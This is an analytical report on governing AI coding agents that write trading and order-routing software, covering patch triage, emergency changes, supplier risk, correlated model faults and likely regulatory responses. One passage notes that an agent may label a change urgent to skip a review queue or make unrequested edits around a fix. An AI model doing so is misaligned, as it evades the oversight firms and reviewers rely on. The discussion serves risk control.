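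Most flaws are probably closer to the bottom row than the top one. Companies and researchers disclosed 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in The Straits Times. The true share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed. A firm is also more exposed to some flaws than to others. Even so, treating every patch as an emergency is probably a mistake.

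Suppose a firm receives 100 patches in a month. Five of them fix flaws that each have a 0.5% daily chance of attack, and the other 95 fix flaws that each have a 0.05% daily chance.

| Policy | Expected cost | Expected extra outages |
|---|---|---|
| Rush all 100 | 60 | 3 |
| Wait five days for all 100 | 36 | 0 |
| Rush the five dangerous ones and wait for the rest | 27 | 0.15 |

Rushing everything is the most expensive policy here, even though it looks the most cautious to someone who thinks only about attackers.

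Nobody can sort patches perfectly. Delaying a patch for a dangerous flaw costs an extra 1.9, while rushing a patch for a harmless one costs an extra 0.35. With these numbers, the firm should patch now whenever the chance that the flaw is dangerous exceeds about 16%. If it waits, it should revise this estimate as it goes, since the daily chance of attack rises sharply once a working attack becomes public.

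An AI agent can help sort flaws by urgency by checking whether the router uses the vulnerable part of a library and whether an outsider could send the router the malformed message. For critical systems, a person should confirm the agent's answer, because a mistake could leave a dangerous flaw unpatched for days.

### Ways to patch quickly and keep control

A firm that prepares tests in advance can do better than either five days of testing or a rushed release. Suppose the prepared tests take four hours and reduce the added chance of an outage from 3% to 1%. At a 0.5% daily chance of attack, the expected loss is about 0.08 from four hours of exposure and 0.2 from the remaining outage risk. The total of 0.28 is less than half the expected loss from rushing. Even at a 0.05% daily chance of attack, the expected loss is slightly lower with the quick tests than with the five-day wait.

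For the router, such a set might contain a replay of one ordinary and one turbulent day, the exchange's basic conformance tests, and a check that every trading limit still blocks the orders it should. Agents can keep these tests up to date between emergencies. Someone should still run the whole set about once a month, because otherwise the firm may discover during an emergency that many of the tests no longer work.

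The firm can also reduce the danger while it tests. Article 10 of the DORA standard mentions "other mitigation measures" alongside patches. The firm might block the malformed messages before they reach the router, or disconnect a service it can do without for a day. Blocking messages is itself a change and could stop valid ones too, but it is usually easier to reverse than a library update.

Releasing a security fix in stages carries a risk that releasing a new feature in stages doesn't, because every server still running the old version remains open to attack. The firm should therefore start with the servers that outsiders can reach and complete each stage within hours. It also needs to check that the old and new versions can safely run side by side.

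Rollback has a similar problem, since removing a security fix reopens the flaw. If the patched router starts dropping messages at 10 a.m., the firm has to choose between a router that works badly and one that attackers can break into. It should decide in advance. One plan is to restore the old version only if the firm can block the malformed messages from reaching it, and otherwise to stop the router and send customers' orders through another broker. A rehearsal would show how long each step takes and whether the block also works with the old version.

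A person outside the development team should also decide whether a change is an emergency, because an agent or developer facing a long review queue has a reason to call it urgent. That person should name the flaw and the evidence that attackers could reach it. The emergency change should contain only the fix, and any tidying the agent does in the surrounding code can wait for the ordinary process.

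The later review needs a deadline and enough staff. If a firm makes 30 emergency changes a week and each later review takes two hours, it needs 60 hours of reviewers' time a week. If only 30 hours are available, 15 changes a week go unreviewed, and the backlog reaches 195 after 13 weeks. The reviewer must also be able to have the fix removed or rewritten. Refusing approval becomes much harder once the fix has been in production for a month, because other changes will depend on it by then.

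A cap on emergency changes can show when they are becoming routine. A firm that makes 200 changes a week might cap emergencies at 5%, which allows ten. But if agents raise the total to 800, the same percentage allows 40, even though the firm can't review any more than before. The firm should therefore also set a fixed limit based on its reviewers' hours, say 15 a week. The limit shouldn't block a sixteenth fix if attackers are already using the flaw, but exceeding it should require a senior manager to decide which ordinary changes to pause until the reviewers catch up.

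## Companies that supply coding agents

A firm can limit how many changes its agents make, but it often has less control over the model that writes them. Most firms rent the model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The agent sends the model instructions and the relevant code, and the model returns edits and commands. When the supplier updates the model, part of the firm's development process changes, even if nobody at the firm has changed anything.

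A coding agent may depend on a chain of suppliers. A broker might buy its agent from a startup that rents the model from an AI developer, which rents servers from a cloud provider. The broker has a contract only with the startup, but a change at any of the three companies can affect the code the broker gets.

### Whether a coding agent is bought-in trading software

Article 4 of the European Commission's RTS 6 leaves a firm fully responsible for its obligations when it outsources or buys software "used in algorithmic trading activities". The firm must also have enough knowledge and documentation of that software to comply. The UK version has the same wording. It's not obvious that this covers a coding agent, which writes the trading software but doesn't run it.

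| Arrangement | Example | Does Article 4 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an algorithm | A broker licenses a vendor's program for slicing large orders | Yes |
| Outsourcing development | A contractor builds a router to the broker's specification | Yes, to the router |
| Licensing a development tool | The broker's developers use a rented coding agent | Doubtful for the agent |

A coding agent works much like a contractor, but its supplier's promises are usually closer to a toolmaker's. A contractor agrees to deliver a working order router, whereas the agent's supplier typically agrees only to provide access to the agent and may not know what the customer is building. If the supplier does promise finished software, the arrangement is outsourced development, even if an agent writes every line.

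A supervisor could argue that "algorithmic trading activities" include writing an algorithm, since RTS 6 regulates development too. The narrower reading, which excludes writing the algorithm, seems more natural, but it would save the firm little work. It removes only the duty to know and document the agent itself, which the firm's description of its development methods should cover anyway. The agent's code is still the firm's own software, and under Article 7 the firm keeps full responsibility for testing its algorithms and "making any required changes to them".

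The outsourcing paragraphs in ESMA's 2026 briefing also cover algorithms rather than the tools that write them. ESMA expects a firm to understand and control the design, testing and operation of any algorithm it gets from outside. The firm's contracts should give it access to data, testing documents and records, and it must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. A firm that uses a coding agent can do most of this more easily than one that buys a finished algorithm, because it already has the code, tests and logs and can switch off the router itself.

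When a firm can't check a technical requirement itself, ESMA lets it rely on a supplier's contractual commitment to comply, though the firm remains ultimately responsible. A vendor that knows its own algorithm can make that commitment, but a model developer is unlikely to promise that code it has never seen will comply with RTS 6.

In the US, Regulation SCI covers systems that another company operates on an exchange's behalf, but only if they directly support functions such as trading. A rented coding agent normally doesn't support those functions directly.

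### What DORA adds

DORA fits coding agents better because it covers technology services in general. It defines these services as digital and data services that a supplier provides through its systems on an ongoing basis, which describes a rented model well. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that the firm downloads and runs on its own servers.

EU firms must keep a register of their contracts for such services. The law firm Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) lists subjects the contracts must cover, including incident notification, business continuity, the return or deletion of data, termination, audit rights and subcontracting. If a service supports a "critical or important function", the contract needs stricter terms and the firm needs an exit plan.

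Executing customers' orders is clearly a critical function. The agent supports that function, in any practical sense, if nobody else can repair the router when the agent fails. If developers still can, the failure doesn't put trading at risk. A firm that keeps its developers' skills up therefore reduces its risk and, arguably, its legal burden.

*Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a July statement from the European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and markets, is mainly about cyberattacks, but two of its suggestions apply directly to coding agents. Firms should include AI components in their technology inventories, and they should keep source code confidential because AI can search leaked code for flaws. A firm that continually sends its router's code to a supplier should know who can read it and how long the supplier keeps it.

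### Whether anyone supervises the suppliers

The EU and the UK can directly oversee suppliers whose failure would affect many financial firms. As of early December 2026, neither had designated a specialist AI developer for this oversight.

The EU authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December thought specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there was no timetable.

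The UK Treasury has designated nine firms as critical third parties. The first four, in July, were the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

Google Cloud is on both lists, and Google also develops the Gemini models. But UK oversight covers only specific systemic services, so the designation doesn't by itself bring Gemini under supervision.

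The EU authorities started with the registers that firms keep of their suppliers when deciding which ones to designate as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). If brokers list only the startup that sold them the agent, supervisors may not notice how many brokers depend on the same model.

Designation would help more with outages than with bad code. Under DORA, the lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. In the UK, oversight is limited to the resilience of the services, and designation is not the same as authorisation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. A model could always be available and still write faulty routers. Under both regimes, firms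 stay responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

### A model update changes the agent's habits

Suppose a supplier updates its model over a weekend without changing the name. Unlike the old version, the new one writes code that resends any message that gets no answer within half a second. This is good practice in most software, but an exchange may have received the first order and been slow to confirm it, in which case the order router's second message is a second order. The agent's tests still pass because the simulated exchange they use always answers at once.

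An update like this doesn't change any running code, so it is probably not a material change to the trading system. DORA's contract terms may not require notice of it either. For critical functions, the supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level, but a model that answers just as quickly and writes different code arguably still meets that level. A firm that wants notice of every model change should put that in the contract.

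The simplest protection is to pin the version, which means requesting one exact version of the model instead of whichever is newest. This mainly lets the firm choose when to change, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. The agent software around the model has its own updates, which can change its standing instructions or tools. A firm can pin the software too, but not indefinitely, because some updates fix security flaws.

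Before each change, the firm can run an acceptance test in which the old and new versions do the same tasks and hidden tests check the results. If a new behaviour affects 1% of tasks, 300 tasks have a 95% chance of including at least one example. The hidden tests must also detect the problem, so a few should use a simulated exchange that responds late.

The overall pass rate can be misleading. Suppose each version fails 12 of the 300 tasks, so both pass 96%. If they share only three of those failures, the new version fails nine tasks that the old one passed, and someone should read those nine. Because a model's output varies between runs, the firm should repeat each task several times before attributing a failure to the update.

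### The model disappears

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) concluded that the UK government couldn't rely on allies and should build more of its own technology.

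A broker can't wait for a national AI industry, but it can estimate the effect of losing its coding agents for 19 days. Its router would keep running, since the code is already on its servers, but development would slow down. If agents normally make 200 changes a week, about 540 would be due in that time. If the developers can write 40 a week, they would finish about 110, and most of the other 430 could probably wait.

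When a supplier withdraws a model, the danger for a firm that used it lies in the few router changes that can't be postponed. An exchange might change its message format on a fixed date, or someone might find a flaw in the message library. The firm would then have to fix the router with developers who may not have edited it for a year, or with a different model it hasn't tested. It also couldn't rerun old tasks on the withdrawn model when investigating a fault.

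A contractual notice period offers limited protection against sudden withdrawal, because a government can order the supplier to stop sooner. A second supplier helps more, provided the firm has already run its acceptance tests on that supplier's model and adapted its instructions to it. But if both suppliers are American, one US order could affect both. A model that the firm runs on its own servers is harder to withdraw. It may be less capable than the best rented models but still good enough for a few weeks of urgent repairs.

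The firm also needs people who can maintain the code without any agent. Article 3 of RTS 6 already requires firms to keep their technical staff's skills up to date through continuous training and to evaluate those skills regularly. The firm could test them directly by switching off the agents for a day each quarter and having the developers fix a planted fault in a copy of the router. If a repair that used to take three hours now takes three days, the firm depends on its supplier more than its exit plan probably assumes.

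### Many firms' agents make the same mistake

Pinning model versions and keeping backup suppliers protect an individual firm, but they are less effective against a fault that many firms share because they use the same model or different models with the same weakness.

The best evidence comes from code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Combining programs in groups of five by majority vote raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. For groups built from a single model, the figure was less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

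Different models also write code with similar security holes. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared automation scripts from several models and found only three vulnerabilities unique to one platform. An attacker who breaks into one broker's scripts might therefore try the same method on another broker, even one that uses a different supplier.

The pattern extends beyond code:

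| Study | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) | Multiple-choice questions | Errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | 568 forecasts | The errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Legal questions | Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time |

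In the Colombian study, a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. The finding about accurate models is more worrying, because it suggests that better models could make fewer mistakes but share more of them. However, both that study, from 2025, and the forecasting study used older models.

None of these studies compared trading firms. Two brokers have different code, specifications and reviewers, so their faults should be less alike than those of two models given the same question. But every broker that connects to an exchange reads the same technical manual. If one passage is ambiguous, agents at 30 brokers may misread it in the same way. Human programmers can share misreadings too, as Knight and Leveson found, but 30 separate teams are more likely to include someone who asks the exchange what the passage means.

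### Why a shared fault is worse for the market

Suppose a fault makes a broker sell shares worth *V* by mistake, and the price falls in proportion to the amount sold. The cost is the amount sold times the fall in price, so it grows with *V*². If ten brokers have unrelated faults on ten different days, the total is 10 × *V*². If they share the fault and all sell the same stock at once, the total is (10*V*)², or 100 × *V*², which is ten times as much.

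The result depends on how prices respond. In many studies of large orders, the price moves roughly in proportion to the square root of the amount traded.

| How the price responds | Cost on ten separate days | Cost on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount sold | 10 | 100 |
| With the square root of the amount | 10 | 32 |

Even in the second case, the shared fault costs about three times as much. Trading limits wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because each firm's limits apply only to its own orders.

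A fault shared by several brokers also leaves their customers with fewer alternatives. When only one broker's router fails, its customers can use another broker. If brokers that handle 60% of orders fail together, the remaining brokers have to handle 2.5 times their usual volume. RTS 6 only requires them to test for twice their recent peak, so on a busy day some of them could fail as well.

Firms already share faults through common suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* mentions an outage at a cloud provider in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms at once. Firms notice an outage within minutes, but a shared misreading of the rules for trading halts could stay hidden in 30 routers for months, until a halt triggers the error in all of them together.

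Supervisors have started to discuss a related risk. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a speech in which Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, warned that firms relying on similar models could react in the same way. She was referring to how AI behaves in markets, but the same concern applies to the code it writes.

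One advantage of shared faults is that a single warning can fix them all. If the first broker to find the misreading tells the exchange, the exchange can correct its manual and add the case to its conformance test. That would protect the market better than asking every broker to use a second model, since the brokers might all choose the same two.

### What a supplier can disclose

Goodwin expects financial firms to ask AI suppliers about the governance of their models, known limitations and failure modes, incident reporting and subcontractors. Suppliers can give useful answers to some of these questions, but others are about things that no supplier can know. The table is a judgement about what a trading firm could realistically obtain.

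| What the firm wants to know | What the supplier can provide |
|---|---|
| Which version wrote the code | The exact version, with a dated list of changes |
| When the version will disappear | A planned retirement date, which a government order could override |
| How an update changes its coding | Results on general coding tests, but not on the firm's router |
| Where it fails | Failures found so far |
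| What it learned from | A summary, since the full data are vast and commercially sensitive |
| Why it wrote a particular line | Logs, but no reliable account of the cause |
| Whether its code complies with RTS 6 | No meaningful assurance |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to produce technical documentation and share some of it with companies that build the model into their own AI systems. A broker that only uses a finished coding tool may not be entitled to it. A small broker also has little power to negotiate special terms. It could do better by joining other brokers in asking for the first two items in the table, which cost the supplier little, and by running its own tests for the third.

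If several customers report the same problem, a supplier might also notice that the fault is shared before any of them does. But it can look for the fault in other customers' code only if it keeps that code, and a careful trading firm will often forbid this to protect its trading strategies. As a workable compromise, firms could report faults in general terms, such as "resends orders after a late confirmation", and the supplier could pass the description on to every customer without naming the source.

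## How supervisors are likely to respond

A supervisor who asks a broker about its coding agents may get a different answer from each department. The developers may see an agent as a tool, like an editor or a compiler. The purchasing team may see it as a service bought from a supplier, and the risk team may see it as a model, meaning a quantitative system whose results somebody has to validate. Each view brings different duties, and no authority appears to have chosen one for agents that write trading software.

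### Tool, service or model

If an agent counts as a staff tool, the firm applies ordinary change control to everything it writes, and the agent needs no separate approval. This approach fits the trading rules best, because they regulate the code and the people responsible for it, and barely cover how anyone writes it. The drawback is that nobody has to examine the agent, even after its model changes.

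If the agent is a supplier's service, the firm needs a suitable contract and, in the EU, an entry in its register of suppliers. These requirements help when the agent is unavailable or the supplier leaks code, but they don't help much when the code is wrong.

Banks developed model risk management for things like credit scores and price forecasts. Someone independent enough to be objective checks the model's design, tests it before its first use and keeps comparing its results with what happens. That comparison is easy for a forecast of trading volume, since the exchange publishes the real figure. For a coding agent, the firm would have to choose an outcome to measure, such as the share of changes that needed correcting within 90 days.

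Validation also takes time. If a supplier releases a new model every four months and the firm needs three months to validate each one, the firm will always be using a model that is three to seven months old. That delay may be acceptable for trading software, but developers who use newer models at home will complain.

The usual tests for models also need adapting. In its February paper on AI in trading, FMSB wrote that validation should at least establish that a model's outputs are reproducible under equivalent conditions. Most coding agents would fail if "reproducible" meant producing identical code twice. The firm would have to check instead whether 50 runs of the same task all produce a router that passes the same hidden tests.

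| Classification | What the firm would have to do | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tool | Test, approve and record each change | A gradual decline in the agent's work |
| Supplier's service | Negotiate terms, register the contract, plan for an exit | Whether the code is correct |
| Model | Validate before use, monitor results, repeat after updates | A fault in one particular change |

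A firm can combine these approaches, and a large bank will probably use all three. For a small trading firm, the sensible minimum is to treat the agent as a tool and run an acceptance test whenever its model changes. Change control has to come first because it is the only one that checks code before that code can send an order.

### Model risk guidance in the US and the UK

US banking agencies have decided, for now, not to apply their model risk guidance to coding agents. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) in April, replacing guidance from 2011. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls for them.

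The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a simple order router isn't a model either. But a router may contain a model, such as a forecast of trading volume. If an agent rewrites that forecast, the bank should validate it again, as it would if a person had rewritten it.

The guidance has little force even where it applies. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that departs from it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, though examiners can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or legal violations. It doesn't cover exchanges or independent trading firms.

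The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

The OCC has since filled part of the gap. On 4 November it published *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, and it covers market activities as well as lending and payments. AI helped prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it, which is how many firms now produce code.

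The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm an agent could do, however sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. A coding agent is hard to place on this scale because it only drafts code, but that code may send a million orders a day. The reasonable approach is to classify the agent by what its code will do and whether it can release that code without a person.

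According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document an agent's purpose, who is authorized to start it, which systems it can reach and when a person must step in. The bank may document these again after a material change. These steps are all worded as "may" because the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Still, a bank that can't explain these points for its coding agents will have a difficult examination.

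UK guidance is wider in scope. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies to banks and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so it could include a system that writes text or code. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) confirms that the principles apply to all types of model. In April 2026, the PRA told these firms to assess their stress-test models against the principles as well (*Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026*, 2026).

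Addleshaw Goddard describes the UK principles as a live expectation "with enforcement bite". A bank could therefore leave a coding agent out of its model inventory in New York but have to justify the same omission in London. If the agent works on code for trading desks in both cities, following the UK approach everywhere will be simpler for the bank. Many specialist trading firms have no permission to use their own capital models, so the UK principles don't apply to them either.

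### Why the EU AI Act adds little

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk uses. According to ESMA, algorithmic trading is not currently one of them, although the list is reviewed annually.

Adding algorithmic trading to the list would probably change little for agent-written code. The new duties would apply to trading systems that are themselves AI, such as one that learns when to buy. To count as AI, a program must infer how to produce its output. A router that follows fixed rules doesn't do that, so it is ordinary software even if an agent wrote every line. This holds even though the exclusion in the Act's recitals, for programs based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", doesn't literally cover rules an agent wrote.

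The coding agent is itself an AI system, but writing trading software isn't a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. The Act also requires some systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI, though a developer using a coding agent already knows it is AI.

Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions AI, but ESMA wants national supervisors to check how firms account for AI in their yearly self-assessments, where firms should state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6. ESMA was writing about AI inside trading systems, but a supervisor could also ask how a firm accounts for AI under the article on development and testing. The firm would then have to describe its coding agents in a document that its senior management approves.

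### What officials said in 2026

British officials disagreed in June about how much the rules need to change, or at least emphasized different things. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech he gave as chief executive of the FCA, Rathi (2026) argued that legislation will never keep up with technology. He thinks some areas still need detailed rules, but in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore". He wants the FCA to act earlier and less formally. His example was buy-now-pay-later lending, which took about six years to come under the FCA's powers, though the FCA intervened before then.

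Six days later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, questioned whether rules that don't mention any technology are still enough. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she told a central bankers' forum that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that more sophisticated ones may be needed. For Reuters, Seers (2026) described this as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

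The speech was more tentative than that suggests, since Breeden wrote "may be needed" and proposed no rule. In April, she had rejected Parliament's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Her examples in June were agents that trade and make payments, and neither she nor Rathi discussed agents that write trading software.

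Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This would still help with agent-written code. If 30 brokers' routers shared a fault, the switch could contain it even if each firm had stayed within its own limits. But somebody would have to recognise the pattern within minutes, and halting the market would also stop the firms whose routers work.

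In the US, officials have mostly asked questions. Bank examiners had begun to include AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to the Reuters report *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). They also asked about Chinese technology and about agents in cyber defence. In Europe, supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

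CFi.CN's Chinese-language report *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026) adds that the US questions cover the limits on each system, who approves its actions, whether the bank can audit its decisions and how fast the bank can shut it down. The report is second-hand, but if it is accurate, examiners are already asking about approval, records and shutdown, which are also the main parts of change control. They would only have to extend these questions to the agents that write a bank's code.

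### The industry's case for existing controls

Firms mostly want supervisors to leave the rules as they are. The Bank of England (2026) found support for its principles-based approach at all three of its roundtables with banks and insurers. Deputy governors Breeden and Woods told the Chancellor that most participants did not yet see a need for detailed rules or guidance specific to AI. This view may have changed since, and the Bank planned to repeat the roundtables during the year.

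FMSB makes the fullest argument, which is that risk comes from the scope and complexity of a task, not from the technique a firm uses. It sees no clear need for a separate framework because model risk management and trading limits already deal with most of this risk. It also warns that a fixed line between AI and other software could soon be out of date. It does ask for a clear owner of the code and a business owner who oversees how the firm uses it.

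Part of this argument is now weaker. FMSB relied on the 2011 US guidance, which it thought applied equally to AI and older models. Two months later, the US agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance still covers most of the AI that FMSB discusses, such as price forecasting models, but it doesn't cover coding agents.

FMSB's argument also relies on the assumption that trading limits are independent of the AI. FMSB accepts that the risks would change if firms put AI into the controls themselves. The argument is also weaker for a firm whose agents write the program that enforces the limits.

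### Proposals that regulators dropped

Three US proposals suggest what regulators can realistically demand.

| Proposal | What it would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, 2013 | Exchanges report each material change 30 days in advance | The SEC adopted quarterly reports instead in 2014 |
| CFTC, 2015 | Certain trading firms let officials inspect their source code without a subpoena | The CFTC softened the plan in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020 |
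| SEC, 2023 | The largest brokers follow Regulation SCI | The SEC withdrew the plan in 2025 |

Exchanges objected to the 2013 proposal because it would have produced many notices and slowed their software releases. When it adopted Regulation SCI in 2014, the SEC accepted much of this objection. Delaying each change by a month was hard to justify for reports meant mainly to inform SEC staff.

Agents would make advance notice even harder. If an exchange makes 200 changes a week and 5% are material, a 30-day notice period would keep about 43 changes waiting at any time. By the end of the month, some will depend on others that are also waiting. Advance notice is still possible, though. The CFTC requires futures exchanges to give "timely" advance notice of material changes but doesn't set a fixed number of days.

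The dispute over source code was about property, because trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret and didn't trust the government to keep it safe. AI strengthens both sides of this argument. In 2015 a regulator had too few programmers to read millions of lines of code. An agent could now search them in an afternoon, whether for a regulator or for someone who had stolen the code. A supervisor who asks for change records instead would learn who wrote and approved a change without holding the firm's strategies.

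The withdrawal of the 2023 plan leaves the largest gap, since Regulation SCI still doesn't cover most brokers like Knight Capital. The SEC withdrew the plan along with other unfinished proposals, including one on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. To revive it, the SEC would have to issue a new proposal.

### How long responses take

Regulators usually act after something has gone wrong, and they rarely act quickly.

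| Event | Response | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | SEC penalty | 1.2 |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | SEC adopts Regulation SCI | 2.3 |
| Flash crash in Nordic shares, May 2022 | UK fines on Citigroup, where the error began | 2.1 |
| Flash crash in Nordic shares, May 2022 | ESMA's briefing on algorithmic trading | 3.8 |
| TSB's failed migration, April 2018 | PRA fine on its technology chief | 5.0 |

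Some of these responses had several causes. Regulation SCI also followed other failures, and ESMA describes its briefing as the result of a 2024 review that the Nordic crash prompted. The delays are still useful for forecasting, because just over two years remain until the end of 2028. If an agent caused an accident on Knight's scale tomorrow and the SEC worked at the same pace as before, a new rule would arrive in early 2029.

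Regulators can move faster when they already have a draft rule. The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, US share prices crashed for several minutes that May, and the SEC adopted the rule in November. The US, the EU and the UK appear to have no comparable draft on coding agents.

### What supervisors will probably do by the end of 2028

These probabilities are rough judgements. Each one covers the US, the EU and the UK together, and concerns code for trading systems or exchanges.

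| Response | What would count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in examinations | Examiners routinely ask firms about AI-written code | 95% |
| Guidance | An official text explains how to classify or record changes that agents write | 65% |
| Thematic review | A supervisor publishes findings on coding agents from several firms | 40% |
| Enforcement | A penalty after an incident, with a finding that agent-written code contributed | 15% |
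| New binding rules | An authority adopts a rule that names AI-written code or coding agents | 10% |

Supervisors will almost certainly ask questions, because asking takes little effort and they have already started. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state supervisors now have a standard set of questions, documents and risk tiers. State supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks, though few of these banks trade by algorithm.

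US examiners may find it easier to question banks about their coding agents than to make them fix problems. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally. While those policies remain, a bank that gives a poor answer about its coding agents could face few consequences until something goes wrong.

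Supervisors are likely to issue guidance because a few sentences from them could settle questions that every firm now has to answer for itself. ESMA regularly publishes short answers on how to read the trading rules, and one could explain who counts as "the person that has made the change" when an agent wrote it. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly and could add coding agents. The probability isn't higher because officials may prefer general guidance on agents, and because many firms haven't asked for anything more specific.

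A thematic review takes more staff and at least a year. The FCA published reviews of algorithmic trading in 2018 and 2025, and at that rate the next would come in 2032, though AI will probably make it come sooner. ESMA also encourages national supervisors to use its briefing in their own thematic reviews. But a review of trading controls might cover coding agents in only a paragraph, which wouldn't count here.

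The figure for enforcement is the product of three guesses. There may be a 50% chance that agent-written code contributes to a serious failure early enough for a case to finish by the end of 2028. At Knight's pace, that means before about mid-October 2027. The authority might then have a 50% chance of finishing in time, and a 60% chance of mentioning the agent in its findings:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15

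The last factor is below one because an authority can penalise a firm for poor testing, and describe the cause as a coding error, without needing to know who wrote the code. The probability of penalties for faults that agents wrote is therefore above 15%, but the public may never learn that an agent was involved.

Binding rules are the least likely response because they are slow to make and regulators have recently withdrawn more ambitious plans. The figure is not lower because such rules could still arise in several ways. Britain is gradually replacing the financial law it kept from the EU with rules in regulators' own handbooks, so the FCA could add a line on agents when it rewrites RTS 6 for other reasons. In the US, state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the banking agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance, according to Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI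 threatens the financial system*. A general AI law could also cover financial software unintentionally.

### The event that would change the ranking

A large loss caused by an agent might not lead to new rules. If the firm had skipped a test or ignored its alerts, as Knight did, the authorities could punish it under existing rules and conclude that they were adequate.

The ranking would change if agent-written code at several firms disrupted the market on the same day, even though each firm had tested, approved and recorded its changes properly. Supervisors would have nobody obvious to penalise, and they couldn't say that better compliance would have prevented the disruption. Binding rules would become more likely than enforcement, with a probability of perhaps 30% if the event happened in the first half of 2027. Supervisors would probably begin with emergency measures, such as an order to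 keep agents away from certain code, because a full rule would take too long.

### Whether rules should mention agents

The speed of AI progress is a good reason to prefer technology-neutral rules, which set the same duties whoever or whatever does the work. Breeden cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024. If that pace continued, agents could handle tasks 64 times as long by the time a regulator had spent two years writing a rule about them. A rule requiring a person to watch each step, for example, might make sense for a ten-minute task but not for a ten-hour one.

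Neutral rules also avoid arguments over which code counts as agent-written.

Supporters of specific rules can reply that the current rules are neutral about only some things. RTS 6 applies whichever programming language a firm uses, but it assumes that a person made each change and that someone in the firm knows the algorithm in detail. Firms have to guess how these assumptions apply to agents. If 400 firms each pay a lawyer £20,000 for an opinion on the same sentence, they spend £8 million on a question that a regulator could answer on one page. They may also get different answers, and learn which was right only when one of them is fined.

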